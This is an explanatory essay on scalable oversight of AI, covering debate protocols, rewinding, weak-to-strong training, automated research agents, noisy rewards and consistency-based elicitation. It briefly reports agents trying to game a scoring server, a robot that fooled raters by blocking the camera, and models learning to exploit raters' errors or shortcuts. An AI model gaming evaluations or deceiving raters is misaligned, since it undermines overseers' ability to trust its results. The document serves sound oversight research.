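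Sound arguments can be long and confusing too. If one 1,000-step argument is sound and another has a single false step, a judge who tests ten steps of each at random will miss the false step 99% of the time. When the opponent in each debate says there is a mistake somewhere, the judge has almost no way to tell which opponent is right.

The debaters may not be able to write out every step for a person or a program to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when a model can work something out in a short computation, the version that people can judge may be far too long to produce.

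### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the game so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice's reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error if she got its direction right, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

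Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts that all have to be true, and one of them is false, but nobody can tell which. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that each part has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent because one part in ten is false. If Alice challenges his estimate for one part, that part will probably be true, and his estimate will be off by only 0.1. To earn more, she would have to challenge the false part, but she can't identify it either.

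But Bob can treat a sound argument the same way. If all ten parts are true and he still gives each of them 90%, Alice can't show an error larger than 0.1 anywhere below the conclusion, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion itself. So the protocol works only for true claims that have a robust argument, a condition called ρ-stability. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being switched from its correct truth value, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for a reasonably small ρ. The ten-part argument has a ρ of 10, since a 10% chance of error in each part can be enough to make the conclusion certain to be false.

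Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies found a drug effective. Suppose 8 of 12 studies are favourable. To remove the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on two of the eight. Spreading the doubt evenly is the least conspicuous way to do this, and it gives each favourable study a 25% chance of being flawed. That makes ρ equal to 4, and Alice can now point to an error of 0.25.

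An honest Alice is sure to come out ahead only if she has at least one stable argument and can answer every question it raises. The possible reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so exposing Bob late in the debate makes up for earlier losses. Bob needs neither condition to defeat a false claim, which he can do on average with somewhat more computing than Alice uses. The protocol rejects a true claim that has only fragile arguments, just as a proof checker gives no reward for a theorem that nobody manages to prove.

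The guarantees may be hard to use in training. An honest prover's expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that minimum is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth a whole point. The amount of computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The original version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the researchers found the error and corrected it in a revision dated July 2026.

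Stability suits empirical claims better than mathematical ones. A claim about a drug can rest on many studies and survive the loss of a few, but a proof usually fails if any of its steps does. Debate between two models therefore gives worse verdicts on mathematical claims than on empirical ones, although mathematics has the better verdicts when a program can check the proof.

### Whether models can learn to win

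In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory studied the debate game but ignored how debaters are trained. That theory shows that a debater with the right answer has a winning strategy, but not that a model can find it. In the paper's setup, the debaters don't know the judge's standards and never see the correct answers. They have to infer the standards from the judge's verdicts on a series of questions.

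For some problems of this kind, debaters can learn to answer correctly after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate, but never if they try to beat each other. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments based on what they will learn from the verdict. This is a problem for the original proposal, which relied on rivalry to keep the models honest.

Wrong verdicts are also more damaging here than wrong labels in ordinary training. Lechner and colleagues describe problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but where k wrong verdicts cause mistakes in proportion to d times k. If d is 20 and 1% of the verdicts are wrong, something like 20% of the answers could be wrong. A learner that sees the labels directly can get its error rate down to about the rate of wrong labels. The result is for the worst case, in which the wrong verdicts fall where they do the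 most harm. Random errors may well be less harmful.

### Rewinding a single model

Debate also needs one of the two models to argue for the truth, and a developer might not trust either of them. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. They use one model and rely on the developer's ability to save and restore its state.

Some long computations call for many separate judgements, such as reading hundreds of pages of company records to decide which laws the company broke. The model claims a result and commits to an answer for each judgement, and the verifier then checks a random sample of the answers. This works if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the answers change. If that share is 1% and the model's result is false, more than 1% of its answers must be wrong, and a sample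 of 300 will include at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time.

The model could cheat by making up answers to fit the questions the verifier has already asked. To prevent this, the verifier restores the saved state before each question, so the model has no record of the others. Barnes's team had used a similar method against ambiguity. In a problem about melting ice, a debater used "the iceberg" sometimes to mean the ice alone and sometimes to mean the ice and an air bubble inside it. The judge could ask an earlier copy of the debater which one it meant, because that copy could not yet know which meaning would help its argument.

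In a test with a digit classifier as the judge, the verifier consulted the classifier about 76 times to check computations with up to 67 million such judgements. The protection disappears if the model can keep notes somewhere the developer doesn't rewind. It also doesn't cover fragile computations, in which one wrong answer changes the result.

### Whether people detect the truth or define it

These theorems all guarantee correct answers, but they don't all define "correct" the same way. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, assume that every statement under review is already true or false and that neither the person nor the model can look up which. Human judgement is then a fallible way to find out. In the formal work on debate, as Zhang and colleagues note, a task is a computation that occasionally uses a human judgement, and those judgements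 define what is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call human judgement the "ground-truth oracle".

The difference matters when people share a mistake. Suppose two models had debated whether the Californian bacterium grew on arsenic, and had narrowed the dispute to whether the growth medium was free of phosphate. If everyone the protocol might ask would have said it was, the debate would have reached the answer that human judgement supports, and the theorem would have held even though the answer was wrong.

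Defining correctness by human judgement makes more sense for questions such as which of two replies is less offensive. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements with no definite truth value. For the rest, their guarantee is about the truth itself, but whoever uses it has to supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person doing the check carries it out wrongly.

More checks catch more false claims, but they also reject more true ones if the judge sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a conference schedule breaks 10 of its 200 requirements. Each random check has a 1 in 20 chance of exposing a problem, so the schedule would pass 50 accurate checks about 8% of the time. But the protocol rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. If the organiser wrongly fails 2% of the requirements that are in order, a perfect schedule would pass all 50 checks only 36% of the time.

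### When the argument comes down to a fact about the world

Debate can reduce a dispute about primes to a division that the judge can do on paper, but to settle an empirical dispute, the judge needs access to the relevant observation. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that nobody ever uncovers. Two debaters can argue indefinitely about whether it shows heads without the judge learning anything.

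When a record exists that can settle the dispute, debate can save the judge a lot of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two models arguing about a large software change. The models narrow the dispute to one function, then to a library that the function calls, and finally to which version of the library is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. Similarly, a debate about a completed drug trial might come down to whether the doctors assigned patients at random, which the judge can check in the trial's records.

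Before a drug has been tested in a trial, debaters can at most narrow their disagreement about it to what would happen to the patients, and someone has to give patients the drug to find out. The debate may help by showing which experiment would settle the question, but it can't replace the trial's result.

A model may also have learned something that it can't support with an argument. Barnes's example is a rule of thumb that worked throughout the training data. To confirm it, the judge would have to go back through that data, and the debaters won't remember how the rule did on each part of it. This problem could affect a lot of what models have learned. Lechner and colleagues argue that a model's advantage over people probably comes less from raw computing power than from facts it has learned about the world.

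### Judges whom experimenters kept in the dark

To test whether a judge can recognise a right answer, experimenters need to know the answer and keep it from the judge. In an early attempt from 2022, Bowman and colleagues had participants answer hard questions while talking to a language model. The participants did better than both unaided people and the model alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for part of this. On factual questions, people who answered correctly sent the model 4.5 messages on average, those who answered wrongly sent 5.6, and people who sent none did best. People may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answer to the others. If a model is right 70% of the time and a person knows a random fifth of the answers, this strategy gets 76% right (0.2 + 0.8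 × 0.7) without anyone evaluating an argument. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model can answer everything the person can. The pattern didn't appear in the other task, which was about long stories that people had no time to read.

Several studies in 2023 and 2024 compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, judges were more accurate with debate when the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This is a weak comparison, because a judge who always trusts such a consultant is right only half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, an earlier and longer version of their paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that stronger consultants made judges less accurate in one of the 2024 studies. In another, which used weak language models as judges, debate had trouble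 beating a consultant that chose its own answer.

Recchia and colleagues studied what happens when people know that a model is usually right. They gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could talk to it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which is too close to 75% to count as a difference. The longer version of the paper adds that reading both arguments did make people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

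The main experiment gave people more time and better pay. Its 106 participants each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question they gave a probability, revised it after seeing an answer from GPT-4, and revised it again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. The researchers had told them that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

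The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who copied all its answers would have done slightly better than either group. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts later judged that only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to lead a layperson to the truth.

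Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. One participant explained that nothing had specifically contradicted the answer, so it had to be right. That reasoning is partly sound. If someone thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose 40% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one, then finding nothing should raise the probability to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.15), or 83%. But confidence would fall to zero for the wrong answers that research exposed, so average confidence in all wrong answers would drop from 75% to 50%. People who weighed the evidence correctly should therefore have become less confident in the wrong answers on average, but these participants became more confident. A developer who used their verdicts to train a model would reward wrong answers that are hard to contradict in 20 minutes.

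Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several rounds, and they say their results have little bearing on stronger methods. Newer work is more favourable to debate, at least with human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before the debate, to separate what it taught them from what they already knew. The human judges improved, but the model judges' results were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Neither change is far from what chance could produce, especially among many comparisons.

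*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate in the use that matters most for training, where a weaker model decides whether a stronger one's answer deserves a reward. The weaker model judged with or without a critic's argument, and debate helped. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but in all four games oversight succeeded less often as the supervised model got stronger.

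### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no judge can recognise the right answer, but several people can each recognise a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness has nothing to do with the heart without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from these judgements about wrong answers.

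Each question has K possible answers, with a specialist for each. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer is in her field. If she says yes, they have the answer, and if she says no, they have ruled out one wrong option. Because they pick the specialist at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be the one they rule out.

Now look only at the questions where the specialist said no, and let q be the share of them on which the model picked the excluded option. A right answer never matches that option. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). If the model's accuracy is A, then q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), and so

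A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

With four options and a q of 0.1, the model is right 70% of the time, but nobody knows which of its answers are right.

The choice has to be random because specialists who could choose which option to exclude would tend to pick the most obviously wrong one. The model would avoid that option too, so q would be close to zero and a mediocre model would seem nearly perfect. The method also needs more labels than an ordinary answer key, about 3.9 times as many in this example for the same precision. It also magnifies mistakes. If specialists wrongly exclude the right answer 2% of the time, q rises to 0.112 and the estimate drops from 70% to about 66%.

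Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to choose between designs for AI agents, and the agents improved. A developer could use the verdicts directly by giving a model 1 point whenever it avoids the excluded option. With four options, a right answer always gets the point and a wrong one gets it two times in three, so the right answer has the highest average score even when the specialist doesn't know which answer is right.

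A shared blind spot would weaken this reward without reversing it. Suppose cardiologists fail to recognise an unusual kind of heart attack. Whichever of the four specialists the developer asks about such a case will say no, so each diagnosis is excluded a quarter of the time and all four earn 0.75 on average. The reward would favour a wrong diagnosis only if one of the other specialists mistakenly said yes.

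## Training on weak labels while the true answers are held back

Sometimes the only available judges know less than the model they are judging, even with help from debate or specialists. A developer can still train the model on the judges' labels, including the wrong ones, and hope it ends up better than the judges. But the developer couldn't check whether it had, because nobody would have the correct answers. Researchers at OpenAI therefore studied the problem on questions whose answers they already had, and withheld those answers from the model.

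*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small language model in place of the human judge. Its procedure, now known as weak-to-strong training, had four steps.

1. Train the small model on part of a dataset, using the answer key, and have it label the remaining questions. Some of these "weak labels" are wrong.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the weak labels alone.
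3. Train another copy of the large model on the answer key. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done with correct labels.
4. Score all three models on new questions with the answer key.

The result is a number called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the small model gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that matched the small model would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1. A student with a high PGR can still be unreliable. In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would get 20% of the questions wrong.

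The students in the GPT-4 family almost always beat their teachers, but the size of the improvement depended on the task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no questions on ethics, common sense, science and other subjects | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Training the student to be confident in its own answers |
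| Finding the best first move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training the student on the text of the replies first |

The last task, reward modelling, matters most for oversight because developers use such predictions to score a model's answers during training. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike takes the poor result as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will stop working well once models know more than the people rating them. He adds that this is only an analogy, since people differ from small models. Reward modelling is also the task with the least reason to treat the answer key as the ground truth, because the key records what people preferred.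 Burns and colleagues could not explain why the students did so much worse on this task than on the yes/no questions.

The confidence method had the largest effect. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical PGR on the yes/no questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It trains the student on a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own current answer. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 but the student leans towards "no". For the largest students, the student's own answer had a weight of up to 0.75, so the target probability for "yes" is

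0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175.

The student therefore becomes more confident in its "no", which improves its answers only if it was right to disagree.

### Why a student can do better than its teacher

A student that learned the weak labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them and have a PGR of 0. A student can do better because pretraining on a large amount of text has already taught it a good deal about, for example, which scientific statements are true. The weak labels then only have to indicate which task it should do, and even a mediocre teacher's labels are usually good enough for that.

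Suppose the teacher is right on 700 of 1,000 yes/no questions. The student agrees with it on 630 of those and on 180 of the 300 that the teacher gets wrong. The student is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong answer, so it gets 630 + 120 = 750 questions right. It agrees with the teacher 810 times, while a perfectly accurate student would agree only 700 times. Burns and colleagues saw this pattern throughout their basic experiments, so their students were copying some of the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once.

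The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with two open models and found that the student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Its explanation is Bayesian. The labels are better evidence for "answer as the teacher would" than for "answer correctly", because the first rule fits all of them and the second fits only some. But the pretrained student starts with a strong bias towards the second rule, and limited training doesn't overcome it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a mathematical version of this idea, in which weak labels bring out features the strong model already has. The analysis doesn't cover how the network's second layer learns to turn those features into answers.

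If this explanation is right, a student should improve less when its teacher's mistakes are easy to learn. Burns and colleagues tested this with two equally accurate sets of labels for the same science questions. The mistakes in one set came from a simple classifier that the student could imitate exactly, while those in the other were random. The student trained on the classifier's mistakes did little better than its labels, while the one trained on random mistakes did much better. In a more extreme test, they added the teacher's label to the text of every question, so the student only had to repeat it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence method from about 0.8 to 0.05.

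Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But the teachers were small language models, whose mistakes the students had no particular practice predicting. Pretraining on human writing gives a model a lot of practice predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, so Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make the problem look easier than it is.

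They also worried that the students might have read the answers during pretraining, since people discuss science questions online. A model that knows something no person knows couldn't have learned it from such discussions. They therefore tested whether weak labels can bring out abilities that a model never saw labelled, using image models that had learned from pictures without captions. The teacher, an old image classifier, was 56.6% accurate. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58, and a stronger one had a PGR of 0.42. So the effect doesn't depend on having seen the labels before, at least for recognising objects in photographs.

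### Agents that search for better methods

By 2026, AI agents could look for improvements themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

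Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their methods, which reached 0.78, shows how a student can correct its labels without seeing the true ones. It treats each weak label as the testimony of a witness who is sometimes mistaken, and estimates how reliable the witness is on each kind of question. It then combines the label with the strong model's own opinion before training. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time on similar pairs, while the strong model gives B a probability of 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of A are

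(0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.58,

which is a probability of about 37%. The student therefore trains on a label that favours B, although the teacher chose A.

Neither the student nor the agents had the answer key, but the agents could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that used the key to calculate a PGR. The correct answers therefore guided the search for methods, even though they never appeared as labels. A developer whose questions cannot be checked would have no answer key with which to calculate a PGR.

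Repeated scoring can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose the agents try 100 methods, each of which would turn the 60% teacher into a 70% student, and test each on 500 questions. Luck moves each measured accuracy by about 2 points in either direction. If these errors are independent, the best of the 100 will typically score about 75%, and its PGR will look like 0.75 when it is really 0.5. The agents also tried to game the score in ways no researcher had predicted, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

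A fairer test is to try the finished methods on other tasks. The researchers applied the two best ones to judging mathematical answers and computer programs, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was about twice the best human-tuned result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to its heavy reliance on the strong model's judgments before training, which are much worse on code.

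A trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced a gain of half a percentage point, which could have been chance. The untrained model had only faint preferences between the replies, which helps explain the small gain. In the example above, if the model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the calculation returns the teacher's 70% unchanged. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting the model's preferences would help. Anthropic says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used the one that scored 0.78. If Wen and colleagues are right, no trial of the method that scored 0.97 has been reported on a model of that size.

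Part of the trouble may be that the earlier agents had optimised a single score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had later agents reduce faults such as flattery and deception, with three to five benchmarks for each fault. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This approach needs several independent measurements of what a developer cares about, and developers have none for many questions that nobody can check.

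### Random mistakes and regular ones

Training could still work with many wrong labels if the mistakes were random. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly chosen labels for every correct one. Each of the ten digits gets about 10 of the random labels, so a picture of a 7 has about 11 labels of "7" and about 10 of every other digit. The best classifier still identified more than 90% of new pictures correctly.

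The classifier needed more data when the labels were noisier. With 10 random labels for each correct one, it needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000. Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others, for instance by favouring digits that look alike. Training still worked until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

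In all these experiments, the chance of a given mistake could depend on the digit but not on the particular picture. Human mistakes depend on the picture too. Suppose one 7 in ten has a bar across it, and a rater reads every barred 7 as a 4. "7" is still by far the most common label for 7s overall, but every barred 7 is labeled "4". A classifier that can detect the bar will learn the rater's mistake, much as a model in the example of 1,000 yes/no questions could gain from a popular false belief.

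The same disagreement has come up over reinforcement learning, where the noise is in the rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and corrupted some of the verdicts on whether the programs were correct. With up to 20% corrupted, the model scored within 1 percentage point of one trained on clean rewards, and with 30% it scored within about 2. The true losses could be larger, given the margins of error, and Plesner and colleagues don't claim that 30% is safe in general. The result is plausible, since random errors at these rates shrink a correct program's advantage in average reward without reversing it.

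*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that such results show training to be robust. An earlier claim held that a model could improve with up to 40% of its rewards flipped at random, but the paper argues that real checkers follow fixed rules, so their errors aren't random. For example, a checker that doesn't recognise 0.5 as equal to 1/2 will reject that answer every time.

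*Rate or Fate?* (2026) asks whether noise in the labels only slows learning or also changes the final result. Randomly reversing fewer than 50% of the labels should only slow learning, but a type of error that the grader consistently misses can change the result, as with the grader that overlooked errors buried in prose proofs.

Developers can partly correct for errors if they know how frequent they are. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections, one of which adjusts the reward so that it is right on average. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 30% of correct ones. A developer can subtract 0.1 from each reward and divide by 0.6, which makes an acceptance worth 1.5 and a rejection about −0.17. Then a correct answer earns

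0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 ≈ 1

on average, and an incorrect one earns 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 ≈ 0. But a wrong answer that always gets past the checker now earns 1.5 every time. The correction assumes that errors strike at random, so it doesn't help with the kind that a model can learn.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, argues that human raters' errors are regular and easy to describe, so the best prediction of a rater's verdict includes the rater's mistakes. He concludes that a model that learns to predict verdicts perfectly and then maximizes them will favor outputs that people wrongly rate highly. In one early experiment, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping.

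Defenders of current methods reply that the robot had learned everything it did from ratings, whereas a language model learns most of what it can do in pretraining. Developers then use ratings to adjust the model slightly, and penalise it for straying far from its earlier behaviour. Stiennon and colleagues varied that penalty in 2020 while training a model to write summaries. As they relaxed it, the reward predicted by their model of human preferences kept rising. Real people liked the summaries better at first, but much less once the model had strayed far enough to fill them with oddities such as triple question marks.

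That result partly supports both sides. A little training on flawed ratings improved the summaries, which fits the experiments with weak labels, but a lot of training made them worse. The developers knew when to stop only because they could ask people which summaries they liked. Burns and colleagues could also check their results, and when they stopped training at the point of highest accuracy, the PGR on reward modelling rose by about 5 percentage points. They describe this as cheating because finding that point requires the correct answers.

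### Planting a flaw

A developer who can't get correct answers can sometimes create a question whose answer she already knows. In Leike's method, described earlier, she damages a model's reply and labels the original as better, which doesn't require an expert.

Leike's team used such labels to train its bug-finding model. People inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them, and the team rewarded the model for pointing them out. The trained model missed far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. Leike guesses that the same improvement would have taken about 30 times as much pretraining. But people had planted the test bugs in the same way, so the result doesn't show that the model is equally good at finding bugs that programmers make by accident.

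Developers can also use planted flaws to estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose a developer hides 100 bugs in a large program. A critic model finds 80 of them, along with 40 natural bugs that programmers confirm. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the critic has also found about 80% of the natural bugs, so there were about 50 and about 10 remain. If natural bugs are subtler and the critic finds only 40% of them, there were 100 and 60 remain. The developer can't tell from the counts alone which case is true.

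A model might also learn to recognise signs of tampering. If the people who insert bugs tend to leave the comments beside the code unchanged, a critic could score well by looking for comments that don't match the code, and miss bugs in code whose comments do match. Leike suggests training other models to insert flaws that are as subtle and serious as possible. This makes the test harder, though it still includes only flaws that a model produced.

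The method suits proofs better than claims about the world. Changing a plus to a minus in a valid proof will usually break it, and a program or a patient student can confirm that it has. For the claim that a drug lowers the death rate, a developer can alter a number in the trial report and train a model to notice that the totals no longer add up. This teaches the model to find inconsistencies in reports, but it provides no label for whether the drug works, because the original report may have been wrong.

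### From easy questions to hard ones

The other way to get correct labels without an expert is to use only questions that are easy enough to check. A developer trains the model on those and hopes that its skill, and its habit of answering correctly, carry over to the hard ones. All the labels can be right, so the model has no mistakes to copy. But she has no labels for the hard questions, which are the ones she most wants answered.

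Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which are rated by how well people do on them. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300, then tested them on puzzles of all ratings. The training helped on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

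The results on the yes/no questions were more hopeful. Burns and colleagues measured difficulty by the size of the smallest model that reliably answered a question correctly. Large models trained only on correctly labeled easy questions often did well on the full test, though including harder questions generally raised their accuracy. In a third experiment, GPT-4 rated the difficulty, and training on the easiest 30% of questions worked very well. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard even though small models could sometimes answer them easily, so the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions may have been smaller than the ratings implied.

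The agents' methods provide some newer evidence from a coding task whose training problems were easy to medium and whose test set included much harder ones. The best method reached a PGR of 0.47 using labels from a weak teacher instead of an answer key, which required some of the skill to carry over to the harder problems. But Wen and colleagues also report that methods that exploited accidental patterns in the coding and mathematics data did well on the separate test sets. A model can therefore pass a test on harder questions because a shortcut carried over.

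Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has proposed relying on this kind of transfer for safety research. In his plan, developers would train agents somewhat more capable than people, largely on tasks that are easy to check, and then adjust them on tasks that are harder to check. If the agents looked competent and safe, and weren't pretending, people could give them the job of making the next generation of AI safe.

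A critic replying to the post asked what would justify trusting the agents on the second kind of task. If a foundation held an essay contest on what it is getting wrong about the dangers of AI, and the judges always gave the prize to the most reassuring essay, training on their choices wouldn't produce a model with better views than the foundation's. Training on thousands of programming problems instead would avoid the bad judges, but skill at programming wouldn't show that the model's views on AI risk are sound.

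Clymer answered that he would look at how people change their minds when they get new evidence, and train the agents to do this as reasonably as the most reasonable people do, rather than to repeat people's current opinions. After a long period of work, the agents should reach conclusions about as good as people would have reached with much more time. This improves on copying the judges' verdicts, because people can often recognise a good reason before they know what conclusion it supports. But people still have to decide which changes of mind are reasonable, and if they consistently give reassuring evidence too much weight, the agents will learn to do the same.

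Two models can behave identically on every question people can check, even if one has learned to give the correct answer and the other has learned to give the answer careful people would accept. More easy questions won't tell them apart, because the two answers are the same on those questions. The student-teacher results from Burns and colleagues are a reason to expect the first kind of model in some cases, since pretraining may make the correct answer more natural to learn. But the results don't justify expecting it everywhere, because the students recovered so little of the gap on reward modelling. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model generalizes well, somebody has to verify it against a signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

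A partial solution is to test models on questions that people can't check today but will be able to check later. A model trained to judge short proofs could give verdicts on long ones, and agents could then try to formalize a sample of those in Lean. A model trained on completed drug trials could predict the results of trials that are still running. These tests may still overstate the model's accuracy, because the proofs that agents manage to formalize and the trials that reach a clear result are likely to be the easier cases. Even 95% accuracy on the questions that are eventually settled wouldn't establish how accurate the model is on the rest.

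## Training for consistency without any labels

Even without a weak teacher's labels, a developer can compare a model's answers with one another. If a model's answers are 56 for 7 × 8 and 6 for 56 ÷ 8, the developer only needs to know that division undoes multiplication to see that at least one is wrong. True statements never contradict each other, so a contradiction always means there is a mistake. Several training methods rely on the riskier assumption that consistent answers are probably true. These methods are forms of unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to give its best answers without externally supplied labels.

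### Sorting statements by a model's activations

Contrast-consistent search, an early method, uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text) instead of its written answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) hoped to find a pattern in the activations that indicates what is true even when the model's output is false.

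For each yes/no question they wrote a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activations for both. They subtracted the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text and did the same for "No", so that the last word itself would not stand out. Then they trained a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of p⁺ and the "No" text p⁻, its loss on that question is

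[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the right-hand term penalises that answer. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. The models are long out of date, but the loss has a weakness with any model. It is zero both when p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 and when p⁺ is 0 and p⁻ is 1, so the probe sorts statements into two groups without indicating which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored the probes with each group taken as the true one and reported the higher accuracy, which required labels.

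### Reversing every label

Three linked claims about the number 1,001 show the problem.

| Claim | Correct label | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 is prime | False | True |
| 1,001 is the product of two smaller whole numbers | True | False |
| No whole number between 1 and 1,001 divides 1,001 | False | True |

The claim about a product must have the opposite label from the other two, which must match each other. Both columns meet these conditions. Rules that only require two labels to be the same or different can't exclude a complete reversal, because reversing every label doesn't change which ones match.

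Burns and colleagues suggest using the word "and" to identify which group of statements is false. The sentence "1,001 is prime, and 1,001 is the product of two smaller whole numbers" joins two claims with opposite labels, so it must be false. The group containing it is therefore the false group, provided the model handles "and" correctly. But this doesn't settle whether 1,001 is prime, because someone can reverse the three labels in the table and leave the compound sentence labelled "false" without creating a contradiction. For 20 unrelated yes/no questions, about a million (2²⁰) sets of answers are free of contradiction, and only one of them is entirely correct.

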